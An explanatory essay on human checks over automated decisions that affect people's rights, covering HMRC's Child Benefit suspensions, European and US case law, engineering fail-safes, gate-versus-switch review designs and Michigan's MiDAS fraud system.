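# Human fail-safes for automated decisions that affect people's rights

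## Automated decisions, interference with rights, and procedural safeguards

Governments and companies use automated systems to flag people who may be claiming a benefit wrongly, faces that resemble one on a police list, and visa applications that look risky. Acting on these results can limit people's rights, sometimes unlawfully, so many laws and policies require a person to check the results first. A human fail-safe is an arrangement of this kind. It relies on a person to stop wrongful outputs from taking effect, and if nobody carries out the check, the case stays in a safe state chosen beforehand. It is a procedural safeguard, which is a rule about how officials must make or check a decision rather than what they may decide.

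### From data to effect

In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began a drive against wrongly paid Child Benefit, a weekly payment to families. Claimants must, with some exceptions, live in the UK, and HMRC had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad without reporting it. It therefore sent claimant records to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which checked them against airline passenger data and identified people who seemed to have left and not returned. HMRC staff then opened an enquiry into each case, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of UK residence. By October they had done this to 23,794 claimants. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC later confirmed 59% of these claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. The rest were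 still open in April 2026.

The process here goes from data to output to decision to effect. The data are the claimant records and passenger lists. An output is anything an automated system produces about a case, such as a score, flag, match or recommendation. Here it is a match suggesting that a particular parent has left the country. The decision is to suspend payment, and the effect is that the money stops arriving.

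Each of these stages went wrong in a different way. The passenger data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure. The matching covered only flights, so someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, never appeared to return. At the decision stage, experienced staff in HMRC's 2024 pilot had checked payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job and dropped 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the larger rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, so it judged the payroll check too complicated and moved it to the end of the process. Because suspension now came first, claimants who had been wrongly matched went without payments while HMRC investigated. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments by the middle of November.

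HMRC is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. A provider develops a system and places it on the market. The Home Office, which did the matching, comes closest to this role, although nobody sold anything. The reviewer is the person who checks an output or a decision, whatever their job title. In the pilot, this was the compliance officer who read the payroll records. The affected person is the parent.

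HMRC told the National Audit Office (NAO) that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff followed guidance and suspended each payment by hand. The NAO reported that account but did not look at individual claims. An automated decision is one made by technical means with no meaningful human involvement, so the classification depends largely on what counts as "meaningful". Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, relies on a similar distinction. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an operator who accepts an output mainly because a system produced it has in effect let the system decide. The published figures cannot show whether HMRC's temporary staff did this.

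### When an interference is unlawful

An interference with a right is any act that limits it. Governments routinely interfere with rights, for example by taxing property or searching homes, which limits privacy. An interference is lawful only if it meets certain conditions, and in Europe two texts set out most of them.

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012), any limit on a Charter right must be "provided for by law", respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people. Under Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, an interference with private life must be in accordance with the law, pursue one of a list of aims such as public safety or the country's economic well-being, and be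 "necessary in a democratic society". Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people further. For decisions about money, the relevant Convention right is the protection of possessions in Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, to which judges apply much the same test.

An interference can therefore fail for lack of a legal basis even when a statute authorises it. The law must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee when officials may act, and it must contain safeguards against arbitrary use. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) gives the example of *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 case about facial recognition. Russian law let the authorities process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice".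 The judges strongly doubted that this wording met the standard, since it seemed to cover any court proceedings. If an interference fails this test, the Court need not examine anything else.

The government has to show that the measure had a legitimate aim, but this seldom decides a case. The Court usually deals with the question briefly, and it readily accepts recovering public money as a legitimate aim. Necessity and proportionality are harder to show, because they depend on how the measure affects a particular person and whether that burden is fair given what the measure achieves.

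The Convention deals with discrimination separately, in Article 14, and neither Article 52(1) nor Article 8(2) mentions it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) gives the example of a Home Office visa tool that used nationality as a risk factor. The department suspended the tool after accusations of "entrenched racism". Better predictions would not have answered that complaint, which was about using nationality at all.

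A policy can meet one legal condition for interfering with rights without being tested against the others, as a recent London case shows. In February 2024, a police facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court and lost (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The judges held that the policy was "in accordance with the law" because it set clear criteria for whom the police could look for and where. But the force had adopted that policy seven months after it stopped Thompson, and the claimants did not argue proportionality. Page (2026) points out in *The legality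 of police live facial recognition policy* that the court tested whether the policy was foreseeable, not whether any specific deployment was proportionate. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

### Accuracy and lawfulness

An output can be wrongful without being mistaken, as the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018) shows. The case involved no automated system, but its facts are the same as those of a case in which a system correctly flags an overpayment.

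Ilinka Čakarević lived in Rijeka, had lost her job when her employer became insolvent, and was too ill to work. In June 1997 the local employment bureau renewed her unemployment benefit, about €59 a month, "until further notice". Croatian law limited the extension to twelve months, but the bureau's decision did not mention the limit, and the bureau kept paying for almost three years after it had passed. The bureau then demanded the money back, and in 2009 a Croatian court ordered her to repay about €2,600 plus interest.

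The applicant had been overpaid, but nobody had misled anyone. The European Court accepted that recovering public money was a legitimate aim. It decided the case on proportionality, leaving open whether the Croatian court had applied the right statute. The mistake was entirely the state's, the applicant had spent the money on basic living costs, and she had no significant income or property. Even repaying in the sixty instalments the bureau had offered would have put her subsistence at risk. The Court found that requiring her to repay placed an excessive individual burden on her and violated her right to property.

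The Court also repeated that authorities may correct their own mistakes, and it distinguished ending a benefit from demanding back what the person has already received. The same accurate finding of overpayment might therefore justify one of these actions but not the other. Lawfulness depends on what somebody does with an output, so an output can be accurate when the action based on it is unlawful, or the reverse.

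| | Acting on the output is lawful | Acting on the output is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is accurate** | A match suggests that a parent has moved abroad. HMRC asks for evidence, confirms that she no longer qualifies and ends the payments. | The bureau really had overpaid Ms Čakarević, but the order to repay everything placed an excessive burden on her, as the European Court of Human Rights held. |
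| **The output is inaccurate** | A match wrongly suggests that a parent has moved abroad. HMRC gives her a month to reply, keeps paying in the meantime and closes the enquiry. | A match wrongly suggests that a parent has moved abroad. An agency cuts off her only income for months, with no notice and no way to object. |

Only the Čakarević cell is based on a court ruling. The two lawful cells depend on the assumption that nothing else is wrong. The last cell is an invented case, deliberately harsher than what HMRC did. HMRC wrote to claimants when it suspended their payments and let them appeal, and it maintains that Child Benefit legislation gives it discretion to act when eligibility is in doubt.

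The top right cell is the difficult one for a reviewer, because someone who checks only accuracy will miss these cases, however careful the check. Suppose a system had flagged Ms Čakarević's file and an official had checked whether the flag was correct. The dates would have matched, the statute was clear about the twelve months, and a conscientious official would have approved the demand. To catch the problem, the official would have had to ask who caused the overpayment, whether Ms Čakarević could have known about it, and how repayment would affect her. The system's output would not include this information, and some of it might not be in the file either.

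### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a flag on a case that lacks the feature the system is meant to detect, such as a parent in Belfast whom the matching wrongly shows as living abroad. A false negative is a failure to flag a case that has the feature. Both terms describe only the accuracy of the result, which in Ms Čakarević's case would have been a true positive.

HMRC's first rollout produced roughly 14,000 false positives, if the 59% figure is taken at face value. The real number may be somewhat lower, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC had estimated beforehand that the exercise would affect eligible claimants amounting to less than 1% of all recipients, and that each would face a small administrative burden. The share was within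 that estimate, since 14,000 out of 6.9 million families is about 0.2%. Yet most of the people whose payments stopped were entitled to them, and a reviewer works through these flagged cases rather than the whole caseload.

False negatives can also harm the people a system overlooks, even though they seem less harmful to them than false positives. In Child Benefit, an undetected error can run for years because a parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. The obvious loss is to public funds, but the person overlooked may later have to repay the money. Ms Čakarević's debt grew every month that the bureau failed to notice its mistake, and she would have had little to repay if somebody had caught it in the summer of 1998.

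When a system's output is meant to trigger help, a false negative directly harms the person who needed it. The EDPS cites a symptom checker that Babylon Health made for an NHS general practice service. In 2018, England's care regulator raised concerns about the tool, including that it had failed to detect heart attacks. Patients may not see a doctor in time if such a tool wrongly reassures them. If an organisation sends its reviewers only the cases the system flags, they will not see any false negatives.

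### Procedural safeguards and substantive limits

HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026. Parents now have a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension, and staff again check payroll records at the outset. The residence rule has not changed, but these procedural changes make a great difference to a parent who has been wrongly matched.

The HMRC process includes all the usual procedural safeguards in some form: notice, a hearing, reasons, human involvement and appeal. HMRC gives notice by letter, but in 2025 it sent the letter with the suspension when it could have sent it before. A hearing need not involve a courtroom, and here it is the chance to send in evidence, although people who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC gives written reasons for its decision. Staff look at payroll records and the parent's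 evidence. A parent who disagrees can ask HMRC to reconsider and can then appeal.

A substantive limit restricts what anyone may decide or do, however good the procedure. The plainest kind is a ban on a particular use, and the EU AI Act contains several. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy combines substantive limits with procedural safeguards. The substantive limits allow officers to use the technology only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or on specific intelligence that a wanted person will be at a certain place. The procedural safeguards require senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment before every deployment. A ban, if people obey it, protects everyone without anyone having to spot the problem in an individual file, whereas a procedural safeguard works only when somebody carries it out properly. The EDPS warns that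 adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes.

Procedure also affects whether an interference is lawful. Article 8 of the Convention contains no explicit procedural requirements, but according to the European Court of Human Rights, the process that leads to an interference must be fair, involve the person concerned and properly weigh the interests at stake. In *Vig v. Hungary* (2021), the Court found that police identity checks were not "in accordance with the law" because domestic law provided no effective limits on them or review of them. ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, reports a judgment of 7 July 2026 about the seizure of an association's documents, including lists with the personal details of more than six thousand people. The Court held that the interference was not necessary in a democratic society,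 since the association had "neither any prior safeguards nor any subsequent remedy". Acting on an automated output may therefore be unlawful because of the procedure the authorities followed, even if the output is accurate and the aim is legitimate.

A person may check an output before it takes effect, either by approving it (a gate) or by having the chance to stop it (a switch), or may reconsider the decision afterwards. The EDPS regards the time before an output takes effect as the critical window, because the operator can still prevent the harm. Afterwards a reviewer can only put things right, which takes time. HMRC responded within weeks of seeing the problem, but 7% of its enquiries into eligible families, affecting about a thousand families, were still open at the end of December 2025.

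## What makes human involvement a fail-safe

Engineers use "fail-safe" to describe how a machine behaves after part of it breaks. The term is narrower than "safeguard", so an official who can stop an output is a safeguard but not necessarily a fail-safe.

### Fail-safe in engineering

In the simplest railway air brake, compressed air travels down a pipe and pushes the brake blocks against the wheels, so if the pipe splits, the driver has no brakes. In George Westinghouse's design, pressure in the pipe instead holds the brakes off, and every carriage has its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure drops, air from the tanks puts the brakes on, whether the driver lowered the pressure deliberately, a hose burst or a carriage came loose. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the British government could order companies to use passenger train brakes that were "self-applying in the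 event of any failure in the continuity" of their action.

Peacock noted in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* (1968), a British Rail paper, that railway brakes had long had a large element of "fail-safe" without anyone precisely defining the word. The modern standard definition, from Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international dictionary of electrical terms, is "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure". The entry adds that engineers should define the safe conditions for each application. For example, stopping usually makes a train safe, but not an aircraft in flight.

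The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a stricter definition for nuclear reactors. In its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a failure must lead directly to a safe condition. If safety depends on a second system starting up, the first one is not fail-safe. The IAEA also says the term has meaning only for a stated kind of failure. Westinghouse's brake is fail-safe against a burst hose but not against worn-out brake blocks.

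Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) express this as a formula for cars in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and give each combination of faults, *f*, a value *o(f)*. The value is 1 if the system stays safe and keeps doing its job, 0 if it stays safe but stops doing its job, and −1 if it cannot stay safe. A system is fail-safe for *f* when *o(f)* = 0. Because each value applies to only one combination of faults, a single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to defeat the claim that the whole system is fail-safe.

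A human reviewer can fail, like any other part of a decision process. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list many ways this happens, including too little time, too little power to intervene, poor training, fatigue and lack of courage. Calling a human check fail-safe therefore means little without specifying which failure is meant. For example, a reviewer being absent is a different failure from a reviewer approving everything.

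### What a fail-safe is not

Organisations have several other ways to cope with failure. Suppose software flags benefit overpayments, and the official who checks the flags falls ill.

| Arrangement | What happens while the official is ill |
|---|---|
| Fail-safe | No demand for repayment goes out until somebody has checked the flag. |
| Backup | A colleague on call takes over the files. |
| Redundancy | Two officials were already checking every file, and the other one carries on. |
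| Fail-operational system | The office has enough cover to go on checking at its normal speed and quality. |
| Manual override | Demands go out unchecked. A manager could stop them, but has to notice the problem first. |
| Appeal | Demands go out unchecked. People who receive one can challenge it afterwards. |

A backup and a fail-safe can work together. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with electronic steering and two motors. If one motor has a fault, it goes limp, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other can steer the car alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, because it keeps working. Likewise, an office can have colleagues cover ordinary absences and hold the files only when no colleague is available.

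The EU's Machinery Regulation distinguishes overrides from fail-safes. Most machines must have an emergency stop, but only as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An emergency stop has no effect until somebody presses it. The rule is stricter for protective devices, which keep people away from moving parts. If a component of the device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or stay still.

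An appeal comes even later. HMRC's claimants could appeal, but their payments had already stopped. Some appeals suspend a decision until they are heard. This is closer to a fail-safe, but the affected person has to know about the appeal and start it, whereas a Westinghouse brake engages automatically when the hose bursts.

### Gates, switches and overseers

Lawyers and computer scientists often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, change or override a decision or alter the process. Baum and Laux compare the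 first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

A person whose signature is required for an output to take effect is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If no signature is required, an official who reads the file and deliberately lets the output through is still a switch. Her choice made no difference to that output, but Baum and Laux do not consider her monitoring pointless, because she would have stopped a defective one.

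Baum and Laux use the distinction between a gate and a switch to correct a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is just one more step towards machine authority. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, from gate to switch, because if the person stays silent, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6.

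People on the loop can act at different times. In synchronous involvement, a person watches the system run and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, a person reviews the logs daily or weekly and adjusts how the system treats later cases. In anticipatory involvement, a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand.

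Only synchronous involvement lets a person correct an individual decision in time to prevent harm. A weekly audit that uncovers wrongful suspensions comes too late for parents whose payments have already stopped. Anticipatory limits, such as a rule that the software may never suspend a family's only income, can protect those parents even when the person who set the limits is absent. In practice, such a rule works like a substantive limit, and it helps only with problems that somebody foresaw.

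Baum and Laux treat a human overseer as a kind of switch with extra requirements. An overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Somebody who clicks "approve" on every file without exercising judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. One person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that people who help run a process may lose the critical distance they need to oversee it. As one remedy, they suggest having somebody independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

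The right label also depends on the process. HMRC's staff suspended each payment by hand, so they were a gate for suspensions, but they were neither a gate nor a switch for the Home Office's earlier matching.

People who act as gates differ in how much they can change. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person can change, using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They treat the software as a machine that can consult an outside source, here the person. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine's result through or halt it. In an "endpoint action", the person finishes the work, for instance by choosing among several options. In an "involved interaction", the software and the person pass work back and forth with no fixed limit on the number of exchanges. Many gates are trivial monitoring, which can be a serious limitation.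 For example, an official who could only approve or reject the demand against Ms Čakarević could not have ended her benefit while waiving the debt.

### If the reviewer does nothing

The Machinery Regulation's rule about missing components suggests a test for human involvement, which is what happens to the output if the reviewer does nothing. This test is an inference from the engineering definitions, which were not written for officials and case files. An output that nobody has looked at takes effect at a switch but not at a gate, so only the gate fails safe when the reviewer is absent. HMRC's arrangement was a gate by this test, because no payments would have stopped if all the temporary staff had been absent.

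A gate is a fail-safe only if it is safe for the decision to have no effect while it waits for approval. When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, the alarm did not call the fire brigade automatically because someone had to confirm the fire first. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the guard who went to check climbed to the wrong attic, and more than thirty minutes passed before anyone called. The confirmation step was a gate, but it was not a fail-safe because delaying the call was dangerous.

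A gate's advantage over a switch depends on how many wrongful outputs the reviewer looks at. Suppose she looks at a share *a* of them and catches a share *c* of those. With a gate, a wrongful output takes effect only if she looks at it and misses the problem, so the share that takes effect is *a*(1 − *c*). With a switch, it takes effect unless she looks at it and catches the problem, so the share is 1 − *ac*. The difference is 1 − *a*, the share she doesn't look at, so the gate has no advantage if she looks at everything. If she looks at 80% of wrongful outputs and catches half of those, 40% take effect with a gate and 60% with a switch.

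This assumes that the same reviewer works equally well in both arrangements, which may be false. At a gate, somebody has to act on every file, and with thousands of files they can start approving without thinking. Suppose the person at the gate opens every file but catches only 5% of the wrongful outputs. Then 95% take effect, compared with 60% for the overseer at the switch in the example above. The numbers are invented, but Baum and Laux make the same point without numbers. They say that an overseer on the loop who can really monitor the system may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves outputs with little scrutiny.

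An automatic safeguard and a human one both failed in a train crash near Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's final report on the accident, the driver very probably became incapacitated soon after leaving the station with the train at full power. The train overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing him and six passengers. It had a "deadman" system, meant to apply the brakes unless the driver kept pressure on a foot pedal or a twist grip. In tests, investigators found that an unconscious driver of his weight could hold the pedal in place with his legs alone. Some drivers also wedged the pedal with a flagstick, and all 29 other carriages in a random sample had matching wear marks, though maintenance crews may have caused some of them. The guard could have stopped the train with an emergency brake but did not. Guards'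 training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers.

The pedal works much like a gate because the train needs a continuous signal from the driver to keep moving, whereas the guard was a switch. A reviewer who approves everything defeats a gate the same way the driver's legs defeated the pedal, since both give the signal expected from an alert person when no one is paying attention. HMRC's first rollout had a related weakness because HMRC kept the gate but moved the payroll check to the end of the process.

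"Fail-safe" describes what happens when a check is missing, and the quality of the check needs a separate measure. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) similarly lists "resilience roles" for people separately from "corrective roles" such as fixing errors and bias.

### Hard cases

If an automated decision takes effect unless somebody objects within ten seconds, there is a switch to stop it, just as there would be if the window lasted ten days. The two windows differ in how long the affected person is protected if nobody acts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "grace period" for how long a nuclear plant stays safe after an accident without anyone having to act. A veto window gives the affected person a grace period that ends when the window closes, while a gate gives one with no end because the decision can't take effect until a person approves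 it.

How long a person has to use the switch still affects whether it is useful. In 2018 an Uber test car with a self-driving system killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues report that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but first warned the employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before it, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, but even an attentive driver could have done little with that warning. A reviewer with ten seconds has more time, but still cannot find out who caused an overpayment or what repaying it would do to a family, and so does not meet Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer.

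**Batch release after sampling.** Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs overnight, and an official reads 50 at random before releasing all 1,000. Baum and Laux call review before release "synchronous with latency", which would make the official a switch. But if the batch cannot go out until she releases it, she is a gate under their own rule about signatures. If she does nothing, all 1,000 outputs remain unreleased, so the arrangement is fail-safe when she is absent.

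The protection for each individual is much weaker, because 950 outputs take effect unread. If ten of the 1,000 are wrongful, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Sampling works better against errors that affect the whole batch. More than half of HMRC's first matches concerned eligible families, so almost any sample would have included some, but the official would still have needed evidence such as payroll records to recognise them.

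Whether a reviewer who can delay but not refuse provides a fail-safe depends on how the delay ends. If the output takes effect when the delay runs out, the reviewer has only lengthened the grace period. The Machinery Regulation rules out the equivalent for emergency stops, since releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. If the case instead stays on hold until a person with the power to refuse has decided it, the arrangement as a whole is a gate, and the first reviewer is one part of it. The test therefore has to cover the whole review process, through to the final decision, and establish what happens if nobody acts.

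**A system that decides which cases a person sees.** Many organisations send difficult or high-risk cases to staff and let software handle the rest. Outputs in the cases sent to staff may need a person's approval before they take effect, but the others take effect without any human check. The sorting is itself automated, and an error in it can let a wrongful output go unreviewed. An organisation can reduce this risk by sending a case to a person whenever the sorting software fails or gives no clear answer, but that does not help when the software gives a clear answer that is wrong.

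Sorting also affects how well people check the cases they receive. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners picked out visitors for staff to search. Early reports blamed human error in the searches. Chiodo and colleagues suggest staff may have grown tired and lost faith in the scanners after searching so many people who were carrying nothing.

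A program that holds its output until a second program approves it may be fail-safe in the engineering sense, if the output also stays on hold when the second program crashes. It is not a human fail-safe, because no person has to look at the case. The two programs may also share a fault, for instance if both rely on the same faulty passenger data. The second program is more useful if it can only hold cases for a person and never release them, because its mistakes then cause delays but do not let through anything the person would have stopped.

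Software can also check the reviewer. A study for the official inquiry into the Waterfall crash concluded that a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps responding, would have prevented the accident. An office equivalent would be a program that stops the queue when a reviewer approves files faster than anyone could read them.

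## What should happen when no one has checked

Holding a decision until someone has checked it is safe only if the case can wait without harm. That is harder to judge for a decision about someone's rights than for stopping a train, because holding the decision may protect one person and endanger another. For example, if an application for an order against a man accused of violence waits in a court's queue, the delay spares him a restriction he may not deserve but may leave his partner in danger. Engineering cannot settle who should bear the risk while a case waits, so someone has to decide.

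### Four unchecked outputs

Suppose the reviewer is absent in four different offices. Each output can either wait for her or take effect without her.

| Output | If it waits | If it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A data match suggests that a claimant no longer qualifies for a benefit | She keeps her income. If the match is right, the state loses money and she may run up a debt. | If the match is wrong, she may lose her only income until she can prove it. |
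| A camera matches a passer-by to a wanted person | He walks on. If the match is right, a dangerous person may get away. | If the match is wrong, police arrest an innocent man. |
| Software rates a report about a child as high risk | Nobody disturbs the family. If the alert is right, the child stays in danger. | If the alert is wrong, officials may take a child from parents who did nothing. |
| Software classifies a post as illegal | The post stays up. If it is a threat or an intimate photograph, the victim suffers and copies spread. | If the post is lawful, the platform silences its author. |

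It is usually safer to keep paying the benefit, since an eligible parent without an income may go hungry if payments stop, while an overpayment costs the state money. Paying can still hurt the recipient, as Ms Čakarević found when the bureau sought repayment. An agency can limit that harm by telling the claimant about its doubts at once, and by not reclaiming money it paid only because its own check was late.

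When no one has checked a face match, the safe state is no arrest. Officers can keep the person in view while a colleague compares the faces. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches before anyone acts on them. Checking after an arrest may achieve little. *System Errors and Due Process*, an essay on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police arrested Herring on a warrant that a database still listed months after it was cancelled. The US Supreme Court let his conviction stand because the officers had acted in good faith and the majority did not consider the error systematic.

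The child-protection alert has no safe default. If nobody reads it, a child may die, but removing a child because of a score may do lasting damage to a family that needed no intervention. The office therefore needs a fail-operational arrangement. If the first social worker does not open the alert within, say, an hour, it should go to a colleague and then to a manager on call, until somebody responds.

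Until a person has checked a post, the right default depends on its content. A moderation system could reasonably hide suspected intimate photographs at once, because the platform can restore a post hidden by mistake but cannot recall copies of a photograph. The same system could reasonably leave political comments up until a person has read them, because a comment about an election is worth little if it is restored after the vote.

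### Before or after the loss

Lawyers usually approach this problem by asking whether the authorities must hear a person before they take something away, or whether it is enough to hear her afterwards and repay what she lost. In the United States, the question arises under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without a fair procedure.

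The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City already had a fairly careful process. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with her and then persuade a supervisor. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter with reasons, and she had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If she did, payments continued until that official decided. If she lost, she could still have a full hearing later and recover all the withheld payments if she won.

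The Court held that this was not enough. Recipients could not speak to the official who made the decision or question the witnesses against them, and many could not write well enough to argue on paper. A later hearing did not fix this, because a person on welfare has nothing to live on while she waits, and having to find food and rent makes it harder to fight the decision. The hearing before payments end can be informal, but the person who decides must be impartial and give reasons.

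Under *Goldberg*, the state had to offer a hearing, but it could stop payments without one if the recipient did not ask. Making recipients ask for a hearing mattered less in New York, where two officials had already looked at the case, than it would with an unsupervised automated system.

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way on disability benefits, holding that the government could stop payments first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court weighed three factors:

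- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of an additional safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court expected a wrongful interruption of disability benefits to do less damage than one of welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Disability decisions also relied mostly on medical reports, and an oral hearing adds less in such cases than when someone's honesty is in dispute. A claimant who won a hearing after benefits stopped received full back payment.

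The factors can be written as a rough inequality. Let *L* be the loss to a person whom the agency wrongly cuts off, *r* the share of cases in which the cutoff is wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that an earlier check would catch. The check is worth having if *r* × *c* × *L* exceeds *K*, its cost per case, including benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. The Court did not reduce the test to arithmetic, and nobody can put a price on a month in which a family cannot buy food. But the inequality still shows that a check has no value if it catches no errors, however grave the loss, because *c* is zero.

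HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries supply some of these numbers, although American constitutional law does not bind HMRC. The value of *r* was about 0.59, and HMRC later restored 5,327 of the 23,794 payments after the simpler payroll check. If those 5,327 families were all eligible, the check caught about 38% of the wrongful suspensions, and running it first would have spared roughly 22 in every 100 families a suspension. *K* was the staff time and training, plus a few more days of Child Benefit for families who had really left. *L* varies widely, because some families barely notice a missed payment and others depend on it. With so many of the matches wrong, the factors favour checking first, even if the average loss was modest.

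The child-protection alert fits the test less well. *Mathews* weighs a private person's interests against the government's, but here there are private interests on both sides, the child's in being safe and the whole family's in staying together. The right-hand side of the inequality needs another term for the expected harm to children in real danger during the check. That harm grows with delay, so it could be very large if the check is a court hearing in three weeks and small if it is a social worker's visit the same afternoon. The factors therefore support a quick check by a person before anyone removes a child, and a full hearing soon afterwards.

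### Suspensive effect and short-lived measures

A challenge has suspensive effect if it pauses the decision until someone rules on the challenge. New York's rule worked this way, because asking for a review kept the payments going.

Grant Bauserman, a former unemployment claimant in Michigan, had no such protection in practice. In December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had dealt with his protest. In September it read what he had sent, found that he had been eligible and returned the money. A computer rule that blocked collection while a protest was open would have prevented the seizure without anyone having to judge the merits of his protest.

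People who owe the money can use suspensive effect to delay payment, and it does not help people who never open the letter.

When waiting for a challenge would be too risky, the authorities can use an interim measure, which takes effect at once and ends after a short time unless somebody confirms it. Under the Children Act 1989, police in England and Wales can keep a child in protection for up to 72 hours. A court can make an emergency protection order for up to eight days and extend it once, by up to seven.

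An interim child protection measure combines two defaults. At first, doubt counts in favour of the child who may be in danger. After a deadline, it counts in favour of keeping the family together, and officials who want more time have to justify it to a court. The deadline matters most, because a measure that is merely called temporary, as Uber's suspensions of drivers have been, protects the person much less if it can continue until somebody remembers to end it.

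### Systems that treated silence as an answer

The accusation against Bauserman came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the agency used to find and punish benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked. When a claimant's records did not match her employer's, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, she was found to have intentionally committed fraud. MiDAS then demanded the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she did not pay, and did not appeal within 30 days, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

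Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The following May, an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later, the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer looking for benefits. Deleting them was careless, but it is poor evidence of fraud.

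The agency's consultants had recommended that MiDAS draft decisions for an examiner to review, although an examiner who disagreed with a draft would have needed a manager's approval. The agency automated the decision instead. In some cases its staff made the finding, but they used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule about silence.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining its fraud cases from the period, which involved 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed the fraud finding in 85% of the 40,195 unappealed cases that the computer had decided alone, and in 44% of another 22,589 cases that the computer had referred to an investigator. Across both groups, it reversed about 70% of the findings.

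Sources often give a higher error rate of 93%, as Carr (2024) does in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That figure comes from an earlier state review that examined only some of the cases. Michigan Public covered the review in *State review* (2016).

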